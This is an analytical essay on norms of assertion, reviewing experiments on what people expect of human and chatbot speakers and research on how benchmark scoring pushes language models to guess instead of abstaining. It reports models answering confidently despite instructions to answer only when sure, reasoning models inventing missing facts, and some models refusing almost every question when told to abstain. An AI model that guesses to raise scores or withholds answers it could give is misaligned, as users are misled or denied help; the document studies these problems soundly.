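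DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, proposes that the force of a model's statements should be proportional to the evidence for them. The proposal doesn't attribute beliefs to models. On this view, if a chatbot with no access to delivery records says that a package will arrive in three to five business days, its assertion is unjustified regardless of its internal states. DeVilling attributes such assertions to training on human ratings, which tends to reward fluent, confident answers, but offers no new experiment to test this explanation.

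The paper's most useful point is that accurate confidence isn't enough. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in each of 50 answers, and 35 of them are correct. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it states all 50 answers flatly, users can't tell that they should expect 15 mistakes.

To compare force with evidence, DeVilling defines a ratio:

Φ = (expected force of the statement) ÷ (expected support from evidence)

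Hedges, or their absence, would indicate an assertion's force, and overlap with retrieved sources could indicate its support. A ratio of force to support near 1 means that the two match, a much higher ratio means overconfidence, and a much lower one means excessive caution. DeVilling presents the ratio as a guiding ideal that isn't ready for use, partly because overlap with poor sources is weak evidence of support.

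A ratio of 1 also means little unless force and support are on comparable scales, and the paper gives no method for making them comparable. Averaging over many answers can hide mistakes too. If one answer has a force of 0.9 and support of 0.3, and another has the reverse, both averages are 0.6 and Φ is 1, even though the first answer is overconfident and the second is too cautious.

Scoring each answer separately would solve that problem but wouldn't catch the misprint. "She was born on 9 June" would match both documents and could score close to 1, even though the date was wrong.

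## Experiments on what people expect of human and machine speakers

If a chatbot repeats a birthday that two reputable sources misprinted, the reasonable-belief norm permits its answer but the knowledge norm forbids it. Defenders of each norm have claimed that ordinary speakers agree with them. Since 2013, experimenters have tested these claims by giving people short stories in which somebody has good evidence for something false. The results vary widely, partly because the experimenters worded their questions differently.

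### Turri's evidence for the knowledge norm

The best-known story comes from a 2013 experiment by Turri, which Graham describes. Maria owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which is extremely accurate but not perfect. A guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Half the participants read that the inventory was right, and half that it was wrong. Only 3% of the first group said that Maria should not tell her guest she had the watch, compared with over 80% of the second. Maria's evidence was the same in both versions, so participants seemed to be applying a rule that assertions must be true.

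The truth norm explains this result as well as the knowledge norm does, so in 2015 Turri varied what the speaker knew. In the story, somebody asks Mallory whether avocados contain vitamin K. Participants tended to agree that he should say they do when he knew it, and to disagree when he didn't. Turri later reported the same link between knowledge and assertion in Gettier cases. But participants in that study had to choose between answers that combined a judgment about knowledge with one about assertion, such as that the speaker didn't know something but should assert it. Kneer (2018) objects in *The norm of assertion: Empirical data* that people may avoid this answer because it suggests the speaker had no good grounds at all.

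### Kneer's evidence for justified belief

Kneer asked separate questions about assertion, truth and knowledge. He also varied the wording, because being allowed to do something, such as wearing jeans to a wedding, doesn't mean that one should.

In his first experiment, 337 people in the United States read about June, who is at a station when a friend asks her the time over the phone. The platform clock says 5.30. In one version the clock works, in another it has stopped but happens to be right, and in a third it has stopped and the time is really 4.18. When the stopped clock happened to be right, only about a third of participants thought June knew the time, but more than nine in ten approved of her saying it. When the clock was wrong, almost everyone recognised that 5.30 was false, but 65% thought she should say it was 5.30, and 85% thought saying so would be appropriate or permitted.

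The second experiment, with 350 participants, used a story about Bob, whose friend Jill drove a Buick for years. Bob therefore believes that she drives an American car, but he doesn't know that she now drives a Mercedes. 14% thought he knew that she drove an American car, but 65% thought he should say so and 90% thought it would be appropriate to say so.

These results count against the knowledge norm and the truth norm, but leave open whether belief is enough without good grounds. Kneer tested this with 149 people, using a story in which a woman at an airport asks Carlos for the gate of the Paris flight. In one version he reads "24" on the monitor. In the other he can't find the flight but has a hunch that it leaves from gate 24. He tells her "gate 24" in both versions. Participants approved 93% of the time when he had read the monitor, but only 16% of the time when he had a hunch. Yet 85%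 thought that Carlos believed his hunch, so they evidently didn't consider belief enough.

### Turri's replies

In *Revisiting Norms of Assertion* (2018), Turri argued that Kneer's answer options were mismatched. Participants gave a plain "yes" or "no" when asked whether Bob should speak, but chose between "really knows" and "merely believes" when asked about his knowledge. People attribute knowledge less often when the options contrast it with mere belief, probably because plain options lead some of them to answer from the character's point of view.

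Turri gave the car story to 201 people and matched the two sets of options. These were the results when Jill no longer drove an American car:

| Options | Bob should say it | Bob knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("should" or "should not", "knows" or "doesn't know") | 93% | 60% |
| Contrasting ("actually should" or "only thinks he should", "actually knows" or "only thinks he knows") | 22% | 2% |

The mismatch exaggerated Kneer's gap between knowledge and assertion, since comparing 93% with 2% would suggest that the two are almost unrelated. Matching the options narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Across both formats, 28% of readers of the false version said that Bob should make the assertion and also that he didn't know it. Turri regards this as compatible with a central tendency to link knowledge and assertion.

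The 60% who said Bob "knows" something false were presumably reporting how things looked to him, and the 93% may have been doing the same. But the contrasting options could mislead in the other direction, because someone who notices that Bob has missed something may choose "only thinks he should" without believing that he would break any rule.

Turri also says that social rules have exceptions. For example, people should give to charity, but nobody breaks that rule by giving nothing today. He claims that knowledge is *a* central norm of assertion, which is weaker than Williamson's claim that every assertion without knowledge breaks the rule. Some of Kneer's results could therefore refute Williamson's norm without refuting Turri's.

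Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel raised a different objection to the watch story. They suspected that mentioning the inventory's imperfections gave Maria a reason to doubt it, and when they left out that detail, most participants approved of her false assertion. Turri replied in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* (2020) that they had changed other things too. In their version, for example, Maria has already answered her guest, and the story describes her evidence as malfunctioning. Turri deleted only the disputed sentence, gave the original question to 210 people, and found that the deletion made no difference. About 19% endorsed the false assertion, and 93% endorsed the true one.

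In a second experiment, Turri asked 399 people whether Maria's evidence justified her in thinking or saying that she had the watch. When the inventory was wrong, 71% of those given plain options said that her evidence justified her in *thinking* so, but only 40% said that it justified her in *saying* so. With contrasting options, the figures fell to 20% and 10%. Ordinary judgments about justification can therefore depend on whether the claim is true. If people say that an assertion must be "justified", they may not mean justification in Lackey and Kvanvig's sense, which a false claim can have.

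### A rule, or a way to succeed?

Alexander Wiegmann and Marsili suspected that Turri's participants had misunderstood his question. "You should take the earlier train" can state an obligation or give advice on how to arrive in time. If participants understood "should" as advice, they may have meant that Maria would fail to tell the truth, not that she would break a rule.

In 2021 Marsili and Wiegmann repeated the watch experiment with a slightly changed story, and 180 of 202 participants said that Maria should not make the false assertion. They then asked these 180 why. Of the half who could choose any number of reasons, 91% said that Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth, while only 10% said that she would violate the norms of conversation. Of the other half, who had to choose between two answers, 64% said that she would fail in her intention without necessarily breaking a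 rule, and 35% said that she would also break one.

Graham concludes that Turri's experiments "do not speak to our norm of assertion". He is right that a majority seem to have answered a different question. But 35% is a substantial minority, and their answers probably reveal something about the norm. Turri replies that truth still mattered after he controlled for practical considerations, but this doesn't remove Graham's worry, because the goal participants named was telling the truth.

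Marsili and Wiegmann then changed the tense and other details so that most people would take the question to be about rules. *The truth about assertion and retraction*, by Kneer and Marsili, reports that participants now sided with the norms that permit reasonable false assertions. Participants could also say that the speaker had broken a rule "inadvertently". A similar option in Turri's story about Brenda and the mislabelled sugar had led everyone to acknowledge the violation. Here almost nobody chose it, and most people said that the speaker had broken no rule. This is the best experimental evidence against the view that people are only excusing unlucky speakers.

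Studies of reputation can test what people expect of speakers without using the word "should". Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) found that speakers who confidently said something false kept their reputation if they had good evidence, while those who confidently said something true on poor evidence lost some credibility. These findings are still compatible with a rule that each assertion must be true, because a listener deciding whom to trust next time has reason to care about a speaker's habits.

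### Three countries and two stories

Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, extended the research to other languages. In his first study, 495 people read either the false version of the car story or one in which Jill still drives an American car. Among those who read the false version, 80% in the United States, 75% in Germany and 83% in Japan said that Bob should make the assertion. Approval was somewhat higher when the claim was true, but it did not differ detectably by country.

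In the second study, 596 people responded to the story about Carlos. When he had read the gate on the monitor, at least 96% in each country approved of his answer. When he had only a hunch, 12% approved in the United States, 7% in Germany and 2% in Japan. Kneer cautions that three industrialised countries aren't enough to establish a universal norm, and that small-scale societies might differ.

Setting the main results side by side shows how much depends on the method. In every row, the speaker has good evidence for a false claim:

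| Study | Story | Question or options | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) | Watch | Should she say it? | 11% |
| Turri (2020) | Watch | Should she say it? | 19% |
| Kneer (2018) | Clock | Should she say it? | 65% |
| Kneer (2018) | Clock | Is it appropriate or permitted? | 85% |
| Kneer (2018) | Car | Should he say it? | 65% |
| Kneer (2018) | Car | Is it appropriate? | 90% |
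| Turri (2018) | Car | "Should" or "should not" | 93% |
| Turri (2018) | Car | "Actually should" or "only thinks he should" | 22% |
| Kneer (2021) | Car, three countries | Should he say it? | 75–83% |

In Kneer's experiments, approval is 20 to 25 percentage points higher when people are asked what the speaker is permitted to do rather than what the speaker should do. But the largest differences are between questions that all use "should". The word's ambiguity can't explain these differences by itself, because "should" is equally ambiguous in the watch and car stories. The details of each story may determine how people interpret the word. Readers of the car story are told that Bob is unaware of the change, which encourages them to take his perspective. In the watch story, they learn that the inventory is wrong just before they are asked what Maria should say.

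The evidence favours a norm of permission that allows reasonable mistakes, because the experiments that most clearly test permission support such a norm. It also shows that people care whether an assertion is true. Kneer and Marsili suggest that truth is a standard for an assertion's success, much as Mehta proposed for knowledge.

### "Gate 42" from a clerk and from a chatbot

All of these speakers are human. Kneer now leads NIHAI, short for "Norms in Language-based Human-AI Interaction", a project that compares what people expect of humans and machines. The University of Graz's *Communication between man and machine* describes a preliminary study with more than 3,000 participants. They imagined asking at an airport counter where their flight to Paris departs from and hearing "Gate 42". There were four scenarios:

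- **A.** The clerk has no idea and guesses wrongly.
- **B.** The clerk relies on the flight's usual gate, which might not be today's.
- **C.** The clerk has no idea but makes a lucky guess.
- **D.** The clerk knows the gate and gives it correctly.

Most participants disliked both guesses and regarded D as successful communication. They also accepted B, even when the answer was wrong, because the person had a good reason for it. This fits Kneer's earlier findings. But Kneer says that when the speaker was a chatbot, people accepted only fully correct and truthful information as successful.

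If the difference holds up, people may not show a chatbot the tolerance they show a clerk. But the full study is not out yet. HERA, a European network that funds humanities research, lists the papers on the experiments comparing chatbots with human speakers as still in preparation on its page *NIHAI*. The university's article gives no percentages, so readers can't tell how large the difference is. It also doesn't explain what participants read about the chatbot's evidence or which countries they came from.

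The missing result for scenario C matters most for choosing between norms. If people accept a chatbot's lucky guess, they are applying something like the truth norm, but if they reject it, they require knowledge or something close to it. The phrase "correct and truthful" could describe either standard.

The article also reports judgments of *successful communication*, which may differ from judgments of permission. A traveller whose calculator gives a wrong total will say that it doesn't work, not that it has broken a rule of assertion. People might call a chatbot's false answer unsuccessful simply because they expected the machine to be accurate. The result for human speakers also suggests that participants may have understood "successful" to mean something closer to "acceptable". If truth were the standard of success, as Kneer and Marsili propose, a clerk's false answer should count as unsuccessful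 however good her reason was.

Even a real difference in standards could have several causes. People may assume that a chatbot can check live departure data, and so think that the usual gate is a poor reason for its answer but a fair one for a busy clerk's. Or they may think that a machine can't have reasons. The University of Graz's outline of the project, *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI)*, lists several factors the researchers plan to track, including the speaker's role, the stakes and how far people see the system as an agent with a mind. To separate these explanations, experimenters could give the clerk and the chatbot the same outdated departures list and tell participants that neither could check it.

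Other work in the project makes it more plausible that people hold humans and machines to different standards. HERA reports that Kneer and Viehoff (2025) found that people facing hard moral trade-offs were more likely to want an AI system to choose the fair option, even if it didn't produce the greatest overall benefit. But this finding concerns moral decisions, and people could hold machines to different moral standards while applying the same norm of assertion to both.

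### Which norm do models attribute to speakers?

In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 language models survey questions about sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Eleven were open models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They ran each model with and without step-by-step reasoning.

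The models first judged whether such sentences made sense when a character called Robin sincerely said them. Almost all the models ranked them below ordinary sentences and above outright contradictions, as people do. Their judgments also depended on what Robin was doing. In one version, a teacher had asked her to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add her own comment, so she was not asserting that the gate was closed. This change raised acceptance of the Moorean sentence by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. Acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without.

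To find out which norm the models attribute to Robin, Zheng and colleagues needed situations in which the norms disagree. They asked the models why she might say various things, and sorted the thousands of replies into 12 states. With the side gate as the example, they are as follows:

| State | Is the gate closed? | Robin's evidence | Robin's belief | What she is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Closed | Closed | Asserting |
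| 2 | Yes | None | None | Asserting |
| 3 | Yes | Closed | Not closed, because of a feeling | Asserting |
| 4 | No | Not closed | Not closed | Reading notes aloud |
| 5 | No | Not closed | Not closed | Asserting |
| 6 | Yes | Mixed | None | Asserting |
| 7 | Yes | Closed | Not closed | Asserting |
| 8 | Yes | A sign she distrusts | None | Asserting |
| 9 | Yes | Mixed, favouring closed | Not closed | Asserting |
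| 10 | Yes | Mixed, favouring not closed | Not closed | Asserting |
| 11 | Yes | Closed | Closed | Teasing a friend |
| 12 | Yes | Closed | Closed | Misspeaking from exhaustion |

In each state, the models rated from 0 to 10 how likely Robin was to say each of four things: that the gate is closed, that it isn't, that she doesn't know whether it is, or the Moorean sentence. This gives 12 × 4 = 48 pairs of a state and an utterance. The researchers used the ratings to classify each utterance as one that Robin would or wouldn't say, leaving unclear cases undecided. They then compared the results with four candidate speakers:

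1. The **literal speaker** may say anything true.
2. The **non-assertive speaker** follows the same rule, except that truth doesn't restrict her when she is reading aloud, teasing or misspeaking.
3. The **justification speaker** adds that she may assert only what her evidence justifies.
4. The **belief speaker** instead adds that she may assert only what she believes.

The candidates differ on 24 of the 48 pairs. In state 3, for example, Robin has evidence that the gate is closed, but a feeling convinces her that it isn't. The justification speaker may say that it is closed, and may even add that she doesn't believe it. Only the belief speaker may say that it isn't closed.

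The Qwen and Gemma families and Claude Haiku matched the belief speaker best, with or without reasoning, and reasoning increased its lead over the justification speaker. With reasoning on, the K2 family matched the belief and justification speakers equally well, and three of the four K2 models expected Robin to use the Moorean sentence in state 3, which only the justification norm allows.

Knowledge was not among the candidates. A speaker who follows the knowledge norm couldn't say that the gate isn't closed in state 3, because it is closed, yet nearly all the models rated Robin likely to say that. This is not clear evidence against the knowledge norm, because the models were rating how *likely* she was to say it, not whether she was permitted to. Somebody who is convinced that the gate is open will probably say so under any norm. If she thinks she knows it, she may even be trying to follow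 the knowledge norm. The belief norm therefore has an advantage in this test, because people usually say what they believe, whether or not they are permitted to.

The 12 states also omit the case on which Turri and Kneer disagree, in which a speaker has clear evidence for a false claim, believes it and asserts it, as Bob does. State 10 comes closest, but Robin's evidence there is mixed. Even with a knowledge speaker added, testing their disagreement would require a state like Bob's and a question about what Robin is permitted to say.

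Another test also casts doubt on whether the models apply a stable norm. Zheng and colleagues had them work backwards from the Moorean sentence to the states Robin might be in. A consistent model should pick only states in which it predicts that she would say the sentence. With reasoning on, the model families wrongly included between 27% and 58% of the other states. Many Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models included state 3, though they had ruled out Robin saying the sentence in that state. In earlier tests, the written reasoning of the Qwen models and Haiku also mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall facts about the paradox instead of working out what the speaker's situation allows.

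### From surveys to a rule for AI systems

The study of Moore's paradox examines models' judgments about Robin, not how they answer questions themselves. A model might describe a norm accurately and still make up a painter's birthday when asked for one. Models' judgments also aren't independent evidence about human norms, because models learn from human writing, including philosophers' discussions of these sentences.

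Surveys are more useful to a developer because they can reveal what assurance users take from an unqualified answer. The developer of the museum chatbot that copied 30 wrong dates from a respected catalogue could say that a human curator would have made the same mistakes. If the Graz result is right, visitors would excuse the curator but not the chatbot. The developer would then have reason to check the dates or have the chatbot name the catalogue as its source, even if no norm of assertion forbade the original answers.

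But a demand for correct answers doesn't determine when a system should decline to answer. The speaker says "Gate 42" in all four Graz scenarios, so they don't show how participants would react to "I don't know". Participants who reject a false answer might be just as annoyed by a chatbot that often declines to answer. To learn which they prefer, researchers could ask them to choose between two chatbots given the same 1,000 questions, one that answers 725 and makes 60 mistakes and another that answers 600 and makes 20.

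## How scoring sets the confidence at which a model answers

Suppose one chatbot answers 725 of 1,000 questions and makes 60 mistakes, while another answers 600 and makes 20. Which one is better depends on the penalty for a mistake. If each correct answer earns 1 point, each mistake loses L points and each "I don't know" earns nothing, the first chatbot scores 665 − 60L and the second scores 580 − 20L. The first scores higher when the penalty is 1 point (605 to 560), but the second scores higher when it is 3 points (520 to 485).

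The scores are equal when the penalty L is 2.125. The first chatbot gives 125 more answers than the second, with 85 more right and 40 more wrong, so its extra answers are right 68% of the time. At that penalty, an answer with a 68% chance of being right scores zero on average.

### From points to a threshold

Let p be the chance that a particular answer is right. Answering gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, while abstaining earns 0. So answering pays when

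p − (1 − p)L > 0, or equivalently p > L/(1 + L)

To produce a threshold t, an examiner sets L = t/(1 − t):

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The top row is ordinary accuracy scoring, under which any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Even a random date for the landscape painter's birthday qualifies, with a 1 in 365 chance. A penalty of just over 1/364 of a point would give that guess a negative expected score. No finite penalty, however large, raises the confidence threshold to certainty.

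An examiner can also reward abstaining. If a correct answer earns a, a wrong one costs b and abstaining earns g, answering pays when pa − (1 − p)b > g, which gives

p > (b + g)/(a + b)

If g is as large as a, answering never has a higher expected score than abstaining. A test that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer is equivalent to one that gives 1, 0 and −3, because subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by 4 turns the first set of scores into the second.

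These formulas give the best policy for a test-taker whose confidence is accurate. Finding out whether a language model follows that policy requires experiments.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, which amounts to the knowledge norm. The model violated this instruction in all three attempts, answering 3 July, 15 June and 1 January when his birthday is in autumn.

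Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Imagine a list of statements, half of them true ones like those in the training data and half of them random errors. Any language model can sort this list, by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above some cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also generate errors:

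error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training data in one respect, and pretraining tends to make it small. The middle term is small for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. If a birthday never appeared in the training data, the model cannot sort the right date from the wrong ones, so the sorting error is large.

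The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data can be used to estimate how many are missing altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. National capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

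Even so, a finished product need not invent dates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out that models can abstain when they are uncertain. Later training could teach them to do so, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers judge models by tests that give no credit for abstaining. Under such scoring, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

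"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine marked each response right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, so even there a plausible made-up answer could score higher than "I don't know".

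The later version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
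| GPT-5-mini, told that only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told that only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the scoring was not stated, o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.09 points per wrong answer would have put GPT-5-mini ahead. GPT-5-mini also scored higher when both models were told to guess, so it had answered fewer correctly because it was more cautious, not because it knew less.

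GPT-5-mini also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Telling it to guess raised the share of questions it answered by about 62 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly by only about 6. Roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so abstaining made sense for anyone who minds mistakes even slightly.

### Putting the penalty in the question

Examiners have long penalised wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues (2025) want each question to state the penalty. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. They suggest confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and give the penalty for 75% as 2, although the formula gives 3. They also want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because developers can ignore a low score on a specialised hallucination test if their models do well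 on popular benchmarks.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers lets one model do well at every threshold, because it can guess more when the penalty is low and abstain more when it is high. If the penalty is hidden, a model suited to one threshold will answer too often or too rarely at another.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether this scoring would reward developers for reducing errors. They used a simple safeguard, in which a model answers a question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The arrows show how the safeguard changed each model's average score on SimpleQA:

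| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, but using the penalty would lead them to adopt it. The safeguard also did better under a penalty of 1 that the question did not state, so the incentive reverses mainly because of the penalty itself rather than because the question states it. Stating that penalty still raised scores without the safeguard, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4.

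The results were much worse at higher penalties. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

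### How far the argument reaches

The experiment shows which procedure earns more points, not how developers train their models. The claim that benchmarks cause guessing depends on developers optimising for benchmark scores. This is plausible, since Google and OpenAI both publish their models' results on several of the ten benchmarks. However, Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under each scoring rule and compare the results.

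Scoring also doesn't explain everything about guessing. Accuracy scoring could explain why the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied never learned to use their internal signs that a question is unanswerable. But it can't explain why a model confidently gives the wrong birthday for the painter after learning the date from a page about the painter's namesake. A penalty for wrong answers would lower that model's score, but the model would have no evidence that the penalty applied.

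Another difficulty, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A nurse who asks for a dose doesn't specify how many points a wrong answer should lose. The developer has to choose a penalty for her or train the model to infer one, which is harder when the same system serves people with very different needs.

The scoring also penalizes all mistakes equally, so a model that gets the painter's birthday wrong by one day loses as much as one that puts it in the wrong century. It has no separate score for a hedged, approximate answer such as "Probably March 1931", though that might be the most useful reply.

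### Announcing payoffs in the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can still state a scoring rule in the prompt. *I-CALM* uses a prompt that announces 1 point for a correct answer, a loss of 1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. By the formula above, the threshold is (1 + 0.4)/(1 + 1), or 70%. The prompt also asks the model to state its confidence and follow five principles, which include telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

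To see what abstaining cost, the researchers made the model give its best guess after every "I don't know". They could then count how many of the withheld answers would have been right. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that emphasises obscure facts:

| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | about 97% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
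| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| Researchers keep the most confident answers | 56.4% | 32.3% | 82.2% |
| *I-CALM* | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |

The everyday instruction to abstain when uncertain made the model withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. A small Llama model given the same instruction answered only 0.2% of the questions. The word "uncertain" doesn't specify a confidence level, and these models evidently interpreted it very broadly. Announcing the payoffs produced a much more useful balance between answering and abstaining.

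*I-CALM* worked better than simply keeping the most confident answers on two of the three models, but slightly worse on GPT-5 mini. Averaged over the three models, it beat the best rival method by 28.7% on abstention quality, defined as the share of would-be errors that a model withheld minus the share of would-be correct answers that it withheld.

GPT-5 mini did not really apply a 70% threshold. If each of its answers had more than a 70% chance of being right, fewer than 30% should have been wrong, but 35.5% were. Either its confidence was too high or it didn't use the payoffs as the formula assumes.

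The reward for abstaining had the strongest effect of the parts of the prompt that the researchers removed or varied. Asking for confidence kept the model from abstaining indiscriminately, and the principles directed its abstentions more towards questions it was likely to get wrong. The principles are the part of *I-CALM* that draws on Williamson's norm, but none of them mentions knowledge, and the ban on assumptions without evidence is closer to Lackey's norm. Their benefit is therefore not evidence for the knowledge norm in particular.

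### Training on correct answers alone

Changing a model's training could have more lasting effects than changing its prompt. *AbstentionBench* offers some evidence about training that rewards correctness. It tested 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. Model size made almost no difference. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as one with 8 billion.

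Two models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained correctly 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. In many cases the written reasoning expressed doubt, but the model then supplied the missing information itself and gave a definite answer. Letting the models reason for longer improved their accuracy on reasoning tasks but generally reduced abstention further.

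In the same study, the Tülu 3 series of models abstained less after its final stage of training, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. The threshold formula would predict this if "I don't know" and a wrong answer both scored zero, because the threshold would then be zero. But this evidence comes from only one series of models, and the final stage changed more than the treatment of wrong answers.

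A developer could instead subtract points for wrong answers during training. The effect would depend on how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. If the model gets 40% of minor painters' birthdays right, answering them all earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points. A model that can't tell which ones it has right will therefore learn to abstain on all of them, including the 40% it would have answered correctly. If it can pick out a group that it gets right 80% of the time, answering those earns an average of 0.2 points, and training will encourage it to keep answering them. The hidden signs that Nguyen and colleagues found suggest that some models have this ability and don't fully use it.

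Training with one fixed penalty for wrong answers would also give the model one confidence threshold for every use. Varying the penalty during training, and stating it each time, could teach the model to adjust its threshold. This would extend Kalai and colleagues' proposal from tests to training, but the model would still have to work out the stakes when users don't state them.

### How often current models guess

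The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a regular measure of guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It reports three main figures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Hallucination rate** is wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).
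- **Net score** adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. This is a penalty of 1, so its threshold is 50%.

The hallucination rate therefore covers only questions that the model did not answer correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* Its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gives the other figures:

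| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

In October 2026 the firm also released version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that most models' net scores fell because the questions changed, not because the models got worse. The hallucination rate should be less affected, since removing a question that a model answered correctly leaves its rate unchanged. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is also 4% under the new version. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so the effort setting can matter as much as the model.

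A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results page listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%. A good model can also have a high rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score under version 1.1, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. Those figures imply that it answers about 12% wrongly and leaves about 9% without a full answer, so its hallucination rate is roughly 12/21, or 57%.

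The rate can rise when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 5 of the 9 questions in every 100 that it now leaves unanswered, and still got 12 wrong, its rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/16 (75%).

Which model is better again depends on the penalty for wrong answers. A hypothetical cautious rival answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4%, so 1.6% of all its responses are wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the rival about 58. If both models kept answering the same questions, a penalty of 9 would give Claude Fable 5.2 a score of −29 and the rival about 46. They would tie at a penalty of about 1.8, which corresponds to a threshold of about 65%.

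"Guessing" is also a loose word for what the rate measures. A model that has high confidence in the wrong birthday raises the rate as much as one that makes up a date. Under a penalty of 1, answering a question with a 60% chance of being right raises the expected score, but four in ten such answers will be wrong and add to the rate.

Developers now have some incentive to care about these figures. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, the firm's overall Intelligence Index takes 10% of its total from accuracy on this test and 5% from avoiding hallucinations. This is a modest step towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since a mainstream ranking now gives some credit for abstaining.

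### What a threshold leaves out

All these tests compare an answer with an answer key. A randomly guessed birthday that happens to be right earns the full point, so the scoring applies the truth norm to each answer. The confidence threshold serves as a secondary norm for a model that doesn't have the key. Neither norm requires the model to know the answer.

An answer key can also be wrong. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier mathematical framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no notion of truth beyond the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that aren't in Wikipedia. Later work by Kalai and colleagues defines errors as falsehoods, but a real test still depends on somebody's records. If the examiner copied the painter's birthday from the museum's misprinted catalogue, a model would earn a point for the misprint and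 lose L points for the true date.

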